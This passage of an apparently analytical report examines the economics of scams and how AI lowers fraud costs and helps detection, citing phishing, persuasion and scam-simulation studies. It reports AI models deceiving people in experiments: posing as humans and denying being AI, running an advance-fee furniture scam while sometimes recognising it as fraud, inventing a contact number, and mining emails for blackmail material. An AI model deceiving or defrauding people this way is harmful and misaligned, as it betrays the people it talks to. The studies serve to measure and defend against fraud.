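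Scammers also pay their victims, letting them withdraw small "profits" so that they trust the platform. Griffin and Mei count about 32,700 likely payments of this kind a year to accounts at Western exchanges, most often in round sums such as $100, $200 or $500. Even at $500 each, they would total about $16 million, or 0.3 per cent of the $5.6 billion sent from such accounts to the scammers.

Moving cryptocurrency is cheap too. Griffin and Mei estimate transaction fees at 0.33 per cent of the money that reaches the exchanges, revised from 0.87 per cent in the first version of the study. They compare this with the 7 to 16 per cent cost of carrying euro notes from Europe to Colombia, and with launderers' commissions of 4 to 20 per cent in older US Treasury reports. On a loss of $100,000, the fees would be $330, while a launderer charging 10 per cent would take $10,000. The comparison is uneven,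 because the 0.33 per cent excludes the cost of getting money into and out of the exchanges.

Many scammers still use professional launderers. Burns Koven reports that a significant share of pig-butchering proceeds goes to Chinese-language laundering networks, which find customers through "guarantee services", online marketplaces that hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. When victims pay by bank transfer, scammers also need bank accounts to receive the money. *More On Pig Butchering* describes a case in which American prosecutors accused two people of laundering at least $73 million through accounts in the names of dozens of shell companies, which served the same purpose as money mules. The mule in Florêncio and Herley's example took 10 per cent, which is within the range of the launderers' commissions.

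Any one scammer is unlikely to be arrested. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05 per cent of perpetrators. Griffin and Mei compared weekly deposits at three large exchanges with the dates of six bans, raids and arrests in Asia, and found that the scams mostly continued. Deposits at one exchange fell when China banned cryptocurrency trading in 2021, but over the following months activity shifted from Chinese waking hours to American ones, which suggests that the scammers had found new victims elsewhere.

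### How much fraud uses AI

Gressel and colleagues asked about AI in 34 of the insider interviews, held from late 2024 onwards, and all 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT in daily operations. Workers used it to suggest replies to victims' messages, polish their tone and translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Some compounds were testing systems in which one worker uses AI to answer several victims at once. No insider described software running the whole line stage, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to the models. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the result shows that AI is common in compounds but doesn't measure how common it is in fraud generally.

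The FBI's complaint data give a much lower figure. Of 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 have an AI tag. The table shows their share of complaints and losses, based on the FBI's figures.

| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints tagged AI | Losses tagged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 1.2% | 0.9% |
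| Government impersonation | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| All internet crime | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The rows for single crime types are approximate, because the FBI's breakdown by type leaves out about two-fifths of the tagged complaints.

A complaint gets the tag if it refers to AI. Someone whose online partner wrote every message with ChatGPT has no way of knowing this and will not mention it. A complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading software, however, would fit the definition even if people had written every message. The tag also doesn't show that the scam would have failed without AI. The FBI notes that tagged complaints account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses, and takes this to demonstrate that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would look the same if most investment scams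 used no AI. The interviews are better evidence of an undercount, because they show workers using AI for things that victims cannot see.

Chainalysis has compared scams that bought tools from Chinese AI vendors using cryptocurrency with scams that had no visible link to such vendors. The first group took in $3.2 million per operation on average and the second $719,000. Some of that gap may reflect size, since larger gangs probably buy more of everything. By the same method, scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as "effective" in dollar terms as ordinary ones, and those with phishing kits 688 times. The accounts alone are very unlikely to explain a difference that large. The comparison group may also include AI users, since any gang that pays for its AI tools by card would be counted there.

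AI-linked scams appear to earn more because they receive more transfers, though Burns Koven suggests that AI is making the larger scams more persuasive. According to the testimony, AI-linked scams had a median revenue of $4,838 a day, compared with $518 for other scams, and received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. Both figures are about nine times as high for AI-linked scams, so each transfer brought in roughly $135 in either group. This estimate is crude because it divides a median by an average, but it gives no sign that AI-linked gangs persuade people to send more at a time.

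Studies of criminal forums find less change. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years, and found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption of established criminal business. Unskilled newcomers gained little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already met their needs. Most people who adopted AI used ordinary commercial products. The exceptions were businesses that already relied on automation, such as social media bots and the manipulation of search results, along with some romance scams.

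In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum, and divided fraud into six stages, from technical preparation to laundering. They found that AI had spread widely in the communities that share knowledge but had largely not reached those focused on carrying out fraud and getting the money out. However, the communities for attacking banks and for laundering are small, together accounting for 3,102 of the 67,976 posts.

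These findings are compatible with the interviews. Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded serious organised crime, and people on such forums mostly discuss hacking, stolen cards and forged documents, where conversation is a minor expense. In a scam compound, conversation is most of the work, yet even there people seem to have remained essential. Since about 2022, payments to pig-butchering scams have dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday. Burns Koven cites this as evidence that the scammers are in East and Southeast Asia, but it also suggests that little of the business was running without staff.

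### Which costs AI can cut

AI would save the most money in the hook and line stages, and in the researchers' small trust experiment an AI agent did better than the human partners at this kind of work. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a conversation in the earlier illustration from $56 to $5.60. The syndicate then breaks even with one $80,000 payment in 14,400 conversations. If one conversation in 1,440 still leads to a payment, it breaks even on victims who pay $8,000 each instead of $80,000. Compounds currently drop people of limited means, and cheaper conversations would give the compounds a reason to keep pursuing them.

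Many of the remaining costs arise only once a victim is ready to pay. Launderers take a percentage, senior staff step in once the victim trusts the scammer, and the small "profits" go to people who have already opened an account. These costs reduce G in the profit equation but do not change C.

Identities add to C. If a $100 identity lasts 1,000 conversations before the platform closes the profile, it adds 10 cents to each. If it lasts only 20, it adds $5, which nearly doubles the cost of a $5.60 conversation. Closing fake profiles quickly therefore matters more when the conversations themselves cost less.

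The capacity of mules and laundering networks can limit how many victims a syndicate defrauds, as well as its profit on each. A syndicate that doubles its conversations gains little if it has no accounts to receive the extra money. AI may help a little, since the vendors Burns Koven describes sell face-altering software, which could help criminals open accounts in other people's names. But recruiting mules and finding exchanges that make few checks still depend on people and institutions outside the conversation with the victim. Sundriyal and colleagues report that the people who discuss these later stages on Dread overlap little with other users.

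AI could also reduce scam operators' risk of arrest. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected compounds, which are hard to hide because they need dormitories, guards and the protection of local officials. Software needs none of these, so the researchers expect raids to speed up automation. Fewer people would then be trafficked into the work, but police would have fewer sites to raid and fewer escaped workers to question, so they would depend more on tracing money.

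## How AI changes the cost and success of deception

The compound illustration assumed that AI makes a scam conversation ten times cheaper and leaves the chance of a payment unchanged. Experiments with phishing emails, a week of private chat, professional canvassers and simulated sales give strong evidence that AI makes deception cheaper. There is less evidence that AI would help scammers take money from people who would have resisted a skilled human scammer, partly because researchers cannot ethically run a real scam to test this.

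### Phishing emails written for one person

Spear phishing took human work because somebody had to look up each recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could do the whole job. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each $5. The volunteers stated their university and field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. Each then got a phishing email with a harmless link, and the researchers recorded who clicked.

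| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary scam email, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Expert | Written by specialists | 54% |
| Automated | Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Assisted | The same, with a person correcting the AI's work | 56% |

For the automated emails, the software searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a message based on it, at a cost of about 4 cents per person. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 per cent. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person.

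The gap between the control email and the other three is too large to be chance. The apparent tie between AI and experts is less certain, because each group had only about 25 people. Fourteen people clicked on the automated emails, so the true click rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 70 per cent.

The expert result is also a weak benchmark. The experts wrote one email, about research openings for students of any subject, and sent it to their whole group. In 11 of the 24 copies, a mistake turned the last 25 words into part of the link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. That difference could be due to chance, but it is unclear how well the email would have done without the mistake.

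Volunteers had told the researchers their field and were expecting an email, which probably raised the experiment's click rates. But only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the message, which would have lowered the rates.

### Where "up to 50 times" comes from

Heiding and colleagues also calculated that AI could make phishing "up to 50 times" more profitable. Their measure is profit per hour of the scammer's time:

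profit per hour = (p·q·m − c)/t − w

Here p is the share of recipients who click, q the share of clicks that earn money, and m the payoff, set at $136 from industry estimates. The cost of sending an email, c, is 1 cent for the expert and 5 cents for the AI. The time per email, t, is 30 minutes for the expert and one minute for the AI. Finally, w is the hourly wage the scammer could earn in an ordinary job.

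They had no data from real phishing for q, so they used marketing figures for how often a click on a company's website leads to a sale. These rates are 0.6 per cent in the worst-performing industry, 2.35 per cent in the median one and 7.9 per cent in the best. At 7.9 per cent, an expert email brings in 0.542 × 0.079 × $136 = $5.82 on average and an AI email $5.79, but a scammer can send 60 AI emails in an hour, compared with two expert ones.

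The 2024 paper sets w at $5.47, an average Russian wage. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), uses a global average of $2.25.

| Version and conversion rate | Expert, profit per hour | AI, profit per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 2.35% | −$2.0 | $94.8 | none |
| 2024, 7.9% | $6.1 | $338.6 | about 55 |
| 2026, 2.35% | $1.2 | $98.0 | about 82 |
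| 2026, 7.9% | $9.4 | $341.9 | about 36 |

The figure "up to 50 times" most likely comes from the second row. The 2026 abstract repeats it, even though the new wage lowers that ratio to 36. None of these ratios means much, because the expert's profit is so close to zero that small changes in the assumptions change the ratios greatly. The share of clicks that must earn money for the scammer to break even is more informative. At the global wage, it is about 1.5 per cent for the expert and 0.12 per cent for the AI, a thirteenfold fall.

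Even this result assumes that the expert spends 30 minutes on every email. In the experiment, the experts wrote a single message for 24 people. Half an hour spread over 24 recipients is 75 seconds each, which would raise the expert's profit to about $277 an hour in the last row and cut the AI's advantage to about 1.2 times. Heiding and colleagues reply that one message would not suit a larger and more varied audience. That is fair, but the message would then have a lower click rate than the 54 per cent in their calculation.

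A scammer also needs the software. The researchers spent 260 hours on theirs, which would cost $16,120 at an engineer's wage. A scammer would recover that cost after about 2,800 recipients at the highest conversion rate or 46,000 at the lowest, and both are small numbers for a criminal group.

### A test on 7,741 university employees

A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested emails on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory phishing training. A web search that started from only their email addresses found information about 4,010 of them. Of these, 3,310 received emails personalised by AI, and 100 received emails written by a senior security researcher, who spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The remaining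 600, and everyone with no public information, received one of two generic messages.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0 per cent for the AI-personalised emails, which they calculate from the emails sent, whereas they calculate the other rates from the emails delivered. The two generic messages together had a click rate of 3.9 per cent. The researchers write in their abstract that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, and they give a factor of 2.74 in the text. Counting only delivered emails gives a factor of about 2.6.

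That factor is still too high as a measure of personalisation, because most people who got a generic email had no public information about them, and they may differ from colleagues who did. A better comparison is the 600 people who had public information about them but got a generic email. The click rates that Czybik and colleagues report for these subgroups average about 6 per cent. Compared with that rate, AI personalisation made a click roughly 1.8 times as likely. This figure is imprecise because each subgroup had only about 100 people, but "almost triples" probably overstates the effect.

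In the study by Czybik and colleagues, the human writer did more than twice as well as the AI, whereas Heiding and colleagues found no difference. One reason may be that Czybik's team used fairly small models that ran on their own hardware, partly for privacy. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles, so a scammer with a stronger model might close some of the gap.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Employees knew that phishing emails were coming in the next few weeks, which probably made them more careful. The university exempted the emails from its spam filter, but this probably had little effect, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 when the researchers tested it.

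More information about a person did not make the email more effective. People with short and medium-length profiles clicked 12.7 and 12.1 per cent of the time, and those with the longest profiles only 6.3 per cent. The researchers found that the AI paraphrased long profiles and strayed from the details, which made the emails less personal. Trimming a long online profile may therefore give little protection. But nearly half the staff had nothing that a search could find, so the AI could not write them a personalised email.

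### Cheap compared with people, expensive compared with spam

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on computing and searches to generate 4,010 emails with AI, or 3 cents each. Suppose a human writer as skilled as their researcher earns the global average wage of $2.25 an hour. Seven minutes of work per email then costs 26 cents. Dividing each cost per email by its click rate gives $1.08 per click for the person and 29 cents for the AI.

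The AI is cheaper per click, but a human writer gets more clicks from the same list of targets. If the list is limited, the human writer is the better choice whenever a click is worth more than about $1.70. That threshold rises to about $29 if the writer earns the American average of $34.55 an hour. Scammers would therefore do best to use the AI on ordinary targets and skilled writers on valuable ones, at least until the AI writes as well as those writers do.

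AI has not yet made it worthwhile to tailor mass spam. Tailoring an email costs three cents, about a thousand times more than the spam campaign in Herley's example could have afforded to spend on it. If personalisation multiplies success by 1.8, it is profitable only when the generic version already earns almost 4 cents per email. However, AI has made it worthwhile to tailor messages to thousands of reasonably promising people, such as the staff of one institution.

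### From a click to a loss

The links in both experiments led to harmless pages. In a real attack, the recipient would still have to enter a password or card number, or make a payment, and the criminal would have to get the money out before a bank reversed the transfer. If criminals already have more stolen passwords than their money mules can handle, as Florêncio and Herley argued, extra clicks may add little to losses.

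A higher click rate also does not show how many people would go further. A well-tailored email may attract curious recipients who notice the fraud on the next page. It may also make people more trusting, so that a larger share of those who click go on to pay. Heiding and colleagues allow for both possibilities, but their marketing figures cannot show which is right. At their highest conversion rate, more than 4 per cent of everyone emailed would lose $136, which is hard to believe of a campaign of any size.

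We can learn even less from the emails about authorised payment fraud, in which the victim often talks to the scammer for days or months before paying.

### A week of private conversation

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment on the trust-building stage of a romance scam. The 22 participants came mostly from a university community. Each chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that imitated human texting habits. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

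Ten participants (46 per cent) complied with the AI, compared with four (18 per cent) with the human partner. Participants also gave the AI higher overall trust scores, with a clear difference for emotional trust but not for reliability. They sent the AI between 70 and 80 per cent of all their messages, and one described the chats as "almost addictive".

The human partners were a weak stand-in for scammers. They were university employees with six hours of training who did this as part of their normal jobs, while workers in scam compounds practise for months and face punishment if they fail. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. Whether someone installs a free app is also weak evidence of whether they would send a scammer their savings.

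Because the participants had agreed to chat every day, the experiment couldn't show whether the AI would keep a stranger's interest after a "wrong number" text. Another ten people enrolled but dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. The result shows that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week and come across as warm, but not that AI is two and a half times as good as a professional scammer.

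Some participants had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them ended up believing that their partner was human. The AI once forgot a participant's name, apologised for being forgetful, and went undetected. Asking directly would not have helped. In a separate test, the researchers told three commercial models to pass as human, and none of them disclosed that it was an AI when asked in various ways.

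Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Choosing between two partners in hindsight is easier than suspecting a single new friend, but participants had evidently noticed clues without acting on them. A warning during the first days might lead people to act on such clues, although it could miss the many scammers who are human and flag the many AI companions that are not scammers.

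### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger human benchmark. In earlier parts of the study, AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

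Professional canvassers, who had every reason to be good at persuasion, lost to AI by a wide margin, which makes it harder to dismiss the trust experiment as a contest against amateurs. But canvassers may not be at their best when typing. Changing one's mind about an issue also requires much less trust than sending money to a stranger's trading platform, and the people in the canvassing experiment had no scam to detect.

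If AI persuades mainly by supplying concrete facts, scammers have an advantage because they can invent them. The victim's assistant also benefits, because it can check a specific claim about a company or person more easily than it can judge whether a new friend is sincere.

### Simulated sales

*I Do Intend to Deliver* tests whether widely available AI models will run a scam at all. In November 2026, Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure told ten models to play a seller who offers free patio furniture and wants $70 in advance for delivery, or half that if the buyer hesitates. The instructions didn't use the word "scam" or try to trick the models into misbehaving. Each model held 120 conversations with buyers, and 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61 per cent) ended with the buyer sending money.

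Grok refused every time. Muse stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations, and Claude Opus usually offered payment on delivery. The other seven models took part nearly every time, and the buyer paid in most of those conversations. In 133 conversations, the seller recognised that the sale might be a scam and took the money anyway.

The four kinds of buyer differed in what it took to make them pay:

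| Buyer | Wants before paying | Paid, where the seller took part |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Somewhere to send the money | 89% |
| Progressive | A delivery date and stable terms as well | 87% |
| Cautious | Some reassurance, such as paying half now | 92% |
| Guarded | Signs of a real person who can be found again | 21% |

The experiment measures whether the seller goes along with the scam and can keep the conversation on course. Its percentages don't show how often people would pay, because the buyers were AI models too. Squire told the credulous buyer that it didn't need much convincing, and told all four buyers that they were in a simulation. Each model also played both sides, so a high score may reflect a persuasive seller or a compliant buyer.

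The guarded buyer's demands were reasonable, but sellers could meet them by lying. Kimi, the most successful seller, gave the guarded buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations and got paid in all 16. Three other models usually or always let the guarded buyer pay on delivery instead. Insisting on payment on delivery protects a real buyer from this scam better than asking for a name and number, which a dishonest model can invent.

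Running both sides of all the conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. Four models that hardly ever refused (DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM) cost less than half a cent per payment. A scammer can choose one of these models, so refusals by other companies' models do little to raise the scammer's costs.

### How many people have to pay

In Herley's break-even condition, d > C/(G + C), d is the share of people contacted who pay, C is the cost of a failed attempt and G is the gain from a successful one. In Squire's figures for the free-furniture scam, a conversation cost 1.5 cents on average and a successful one gains $70. As an illustration, the scam breaks even if 0.015/70.015 of the people contacted pay, or about 1 in 4,700. If a failed attempt costs $20, as in one of Herley's examples, the share is 20/90, or more than 1 in 5. No scammer could expect that many strangers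 to pay, so the scammer would have to select victims very carefully.

The 1.5 cents covers only the cost of the AI reading and writing text. It includes the buyer's side, which a real scammer would not pay for, but leaves out nearly all the scammer's other costs. The scammer needs a marketplace account, a listing that moderators do not remove, and an account to receive the payments. Setting up and supervising the software takes time, and some victims will get their payments reversed.

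These costs can easily exceed the cost of the conversation. If the $100 fake identity from the scam compounds lasts for 1,000 conversations, each one costs 11.5 cents in total and about 1 person in 610 must pay. If the marketplace closes the account after 20 conversations, each one costs just over $5 and the share rises to 1 in 15. Removing fake accounts quickly would hurt this scammer far more than doubling the price of AI.

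A romance scam also lasts much longer than a furniture sale, where buyers who paid usually did so by the third turn. At around half a cent per turn, a month of chat with 40 turns a day would cost about $6. That is close to the $5.60 assumed for the compounds, and well below the $56 for a human worker. It could cost several times more if the model has to process a long chat history for every reply, or less than $1 with the cheapest models. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI, but at these prices that may no longer be true.

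### Attacks tailored to each person

Cheap AI may also change what scammers offer people. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that attackers have so far had to choose between depth and breadth. They could put great effort into one rich target, or use the same attack on millions of people and take a little from some of them. Their simple model of an attack's value is

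value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of developing the attack

Tailoring attacks to individual victims raises the profit from each one, but it used to require human work every time, which made it too expensive for mass attacks. Ransomware, which locks a person's files until they pay, is the usual compromise because nearly everyone wants their files back. But most people would pay more to protect something else, and an AI that can read their messages could look for it.

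The researchers tried this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, a secret a blackmailer could use. Reading all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least about $20 per employee. A simpler search for passwords cost $60 to $100 and found about twice as many as a conventional program that cost $1.50.

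Carlini and colleagues accept that some of these attacks were too expensive to use widely in 2025. They expect that to change, and note that one small model was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. A hundredfold drop in price would reduce the $20 to 20 cents.

The argument also applies to scams, although it was made about blackmail by attackers who have already broken into the victim's computer. In Herley's model, a person is viable for a particular scam, so someone who would never buy cryptocurrency might still pay a fake vet's bill for a sick dog. Suppose there are ten scams, each of which would work on a different 1 per cent of the population. A scammer with one script can rob at most 1 per cent of people, while one who can find out which scam suits each person can rob up to 10 per cent. In reality the groups would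 overlap, so the gain would be smaller. Tailoring would still raise victim density, while cheap conversation lowers the density a scammer needs.

### Less reason to filter

Herley's formulas also show how much a scammer's need to be selective depends on cost. The table illustrates this for the $70 scam, assuming that 1 person in 1,000 is viable and that the scammer has the 90 per cent classifier described earlier. It uses the costs from the free-furniture calculation, and its last two columns are for a population of one million.

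| Cost of a failed attempt | Viable people pursued | Everyone pursued | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1.3% | about 40 | 13 |
| $5 | 7% | about 600 | 74 |
| 11.5 cents | 74% | about 120,000 | 737 |
| 1.5 cents | 96% | about 480,000 | 960 |

In this example, lower costs alone increase the number of victims more than seventyfold, even though people are no more gullible and the scammer is no better at judging them. Most of that increase comes before the cost reaches Squire's 1.5 cents, so accounts and listings have to be cheap but not free. At $5 per attempt, the scammer would still leave 93 per cent of viable people alone.

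At these prices, scammers no longer have a reason to open with an implausible message. In the earlier example, the absurd email was more profitable than the believable one only when each conversation cost more than about $3.33. Scam compounds could also keep talking to people who express doubts, some of whom would eventually pay.

Scammers would still have to choose whom to pass on to senior staff and whose payments to run through a limited supply of mule accounts. But they could choose at the end of a conversation, when they know much more about the person. They would also get better at choosing because they would have more examples of people who paid, which would ease Herley's Catch-22. In the first row of the table, a scammer working through a million people gets 13 such examples, compared with 960 in the last row.

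## What a protective assistant can do and how well it detects fraud

An assistant can act at five points in a scam: when a message or call arrives, when a stranger claims an identity, during the conversation that follows, when the user is about to pay, and after the money has gone. Later in the scam, it has more evidence but less time, and it needs access to more of the user's life. Acting at most of these points lowers d, the share of people who are viable targets in Herley's profit equation, because someone whose assistant stops the payment is no longer viable. Acting at some of them also lowers G, the scammer's gain. Raising C, the cost of a failed attempt, matters less now that software can hold a month-long conversation for a few dollars.

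### Screening messages and calls

Screening needs the least access. The assistant must be able to read each incoming message, see who sent it, and label or hide it. When it catches a scam, d falls because the user never replies. But the scammer loses only the cost of the message, which is a few cents even for a tailored email, and can easily try again.

Heiding and colleagues sent AI-written phishing emails to volunteers and also tested whether AI could recognise such emails. They asked two models from 2024 to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was, and counted any score above 50 per cent as a detection.

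| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sent to the volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Everyday phishing from online databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude caught 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails. All ten that it missed were everyday phishing, which the researchers had expected to be easy. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails, partly because the cut-off was high relative to the scores it gave. Its average scores for the AI-written emails were between 24 and 50, compared with 22 for the legitimate ones, so a lower cut-off would have caught more phishing but also produced more false alarms.

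Claude's result is less reliable than it looks. One tool, working from one set of instructions, wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails, so the test mostly measures how well Claude recognises that tool's style. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of legitimate emails would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 18.

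Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, ran a larger test that simulated a user pasting a suspicious message into a chatbot and asking whether it is a scam. They collected 175,430 message exchanges that Reddit users had posted as scams between 2020 and 2025, and used a set of ordinary chats for comparison. The best model, Llama 3.3, missed 6.9 per cent of the scams and flagged 0.5 per cent of the ordinary chats. GPT-5 missed 18.8 per cent of the scams. A model trained specifically on invented fraud transcripts flagged 60.2 per cent of the ordinary chats, too many to be useful.

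The models did well on fake parcel and toll notices, which follow templates, and worst on "wrong number" scams. The text "Is this David?" contains nothing fraudulent, so no detector can reliably tell a scammer from someone who has mistyped a number. The ordinary chats were about general topics, unlike messages from strangers, so the rate in real use is probably higher than 0.5 per cent. A chatbot can help in this way only if the user already has doubts.

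Looking up links in security databases works much less well. Lu and Butler checked 31,288 links from the scam messages on VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products. Only about one link in ten had been flagged by any product. Nobody had submitted 22,344 of the links for analysis, and no product had flagged another 5,729. An assistant therefore has to examine the linked page itself.

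Phone calls are harder because the assistant has to listen as well as read, and a warning is useful only if it comes before the call ends. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (Eren, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 recorded calls. The models did better with transcripts than with audio, and having a native speaker correct the transcripts made little difference, so speech recognition errors don't seem to be the main obstacle. *One Size Fits All?* (2025), a study of privacy in phone-scam detection, reports that earlier researchers found other problems, including models that missed scams and made up details.

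### Few scams among many messages

Even an accurate detector gives mostly wrong warnings if scams are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 messages are scams. A detector that catches 95 per cent of scams and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest messages gives 19 correct warnings and about 100 wrong ones. The table illustrates how this compares with other error rates, including two from published tests.

| Scams caught | Honest messages flagged | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings | Share correct |
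|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 93.1% (Llama 3.3, Lu and Butler) | 0.5% | 19 | 50 | 27% |
| 97.25% (Claude, Heiding and colleagues) | unknown, perhaps up to 15% | 19 | 0 to 1,500 | 1% to 100% |

An assistant looking for rare scams wastes its user's attention on honest messages, much as a scammer looking for rare victims wastes effort on people who will never pay. A user who finds that five warnings in six are wrong will soon ignore them all.

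The assistant can give fewer wrong warnings without a better detector. If 9,000 of the 10,000 messages come from people the user knows, and all 20 scams come from strangers, checking only the strangers' messages cuts the wrong warnings from 100 to about 10. But the assistant would then miss a scammer who had taken over a friend's account.

The assistant can also investigate before it interrupts the user. Suppose the 119 flagged messages in the first row go to a slower check, which confirms 95 per cent of the scams and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the rest. The user would see 18 correct warnings and 5 wrong ones. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is optimistic if the same model does both.

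Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, depending on the model, and that most models already save more than they cost to run. The saving depends on how common scams are. At 20 scams in 10,000 messages, screening costs $1.50 to $4.50 per scam, because the assistant has to read all the legitimate mail too. The scammer pays 3 or 4 cents to write each scam email. If 10.4 per cent of recipients click, as with the AI-personalised emails at the German university, and 7.9 per cent of those lose $136, each scam email costs its recipient about $1.12 on average. Screening every message with these models would then cost more than it saved, but a cheap filter that passed on only the doubtful messages would probably make screening worthwhile. Messages that open a long investment scam justify much more spending, because far more money is at stake.

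### Checking an identity through a separate channel

If a message claims to come from a bank, the assistant can find the bank's number on its official website and call it, ignoring any number in the message. To do this, it needs the sender's contact details, a way to search for the organisation's real ones, and permission to contact people on the user's behalf. A successful check lowers d for every scam that impersonates a real organisation, however persuasive the message is. It would have caught the email that told the buyer in Missouri to send $1.3 million to the wrong account.

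Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a simple version of this. Their software, a redesign of an earlier system, picks out the phone numbers, email addresses, links and company names in a message, searches for the company's real details and compares the two. On single text messages, it caught all 287 phishing messages and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of legitimate ones. The earlier system, running on the same model, caught 91.3 per cent of the phishing messages and tended to miss false contact details for lesser-known companies.

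In longer conversations, removing the identity check did not change how many scams the system caught, but it raised the number of false alarms from 4 to 10 in 150 honest conversations. Checking an identity can therefore clear innocent people as well as expose scammers, which is useful when most suspicions are wrong.

The check is less useful when the scammer has invented an identity instead of stealing one, because there is no real firm to call. The assistant can only notice that it finds no trace of the person. That is weak evidence, since a web search also found nothing about nearly half the employees of that university. A trading platform with no history or licence is more suspicious than a private person with no online profile, so checking where the money would go may work better than checking the person.

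### Following a conversation over weeks

To follow a long scam, the assistant has to read both sides of the conversation, on every app the conversation moves to, and remember what it has read. Adnan and colleagues' software keeps a running summary. After the first three messages, it records who the other person claims to be, what has happened and how threatening the exchange looks. It updates the summary every five messages, or every two if the conversation has started to look suspicious.

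In a test on 83 real romance scams, half of them longer than 469 messages, the system flagged all 83, half of them by the sixth message. A version given only the last six messages caught 48.2 per cent, and one that checked each message separately caught 7.1 per cent. A filter for single messages misses nearly all romance scams because the evidence is spread over the whole conversation.

This collection contains no honest conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore assembled a second collection with 128 scams and 150 honest conversations. The system caught 126 of the scams and wrongly flagged 4 of the honest conversations (2.7 per cent). False alarms were more common among 76 honest conversations that the researchers wrote to begin like scams, for example with a recruiter making contact or a relative asking for money. The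 system flagged 5 of these (6.6 per cent), including 2 of the 10 that began with a wrong number.

Neither set includes a long, honest conversation with a stranger. The longest of the 150 conversations had 32 turns. People who meet on a dating site may exchange hundreds of messages, and the assistant would check them repeatedly. If each check had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 100 checks would give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one. Real courtship between strangers is probably the hardest case for a romance-scam detector, and the published error rates don't cover it.

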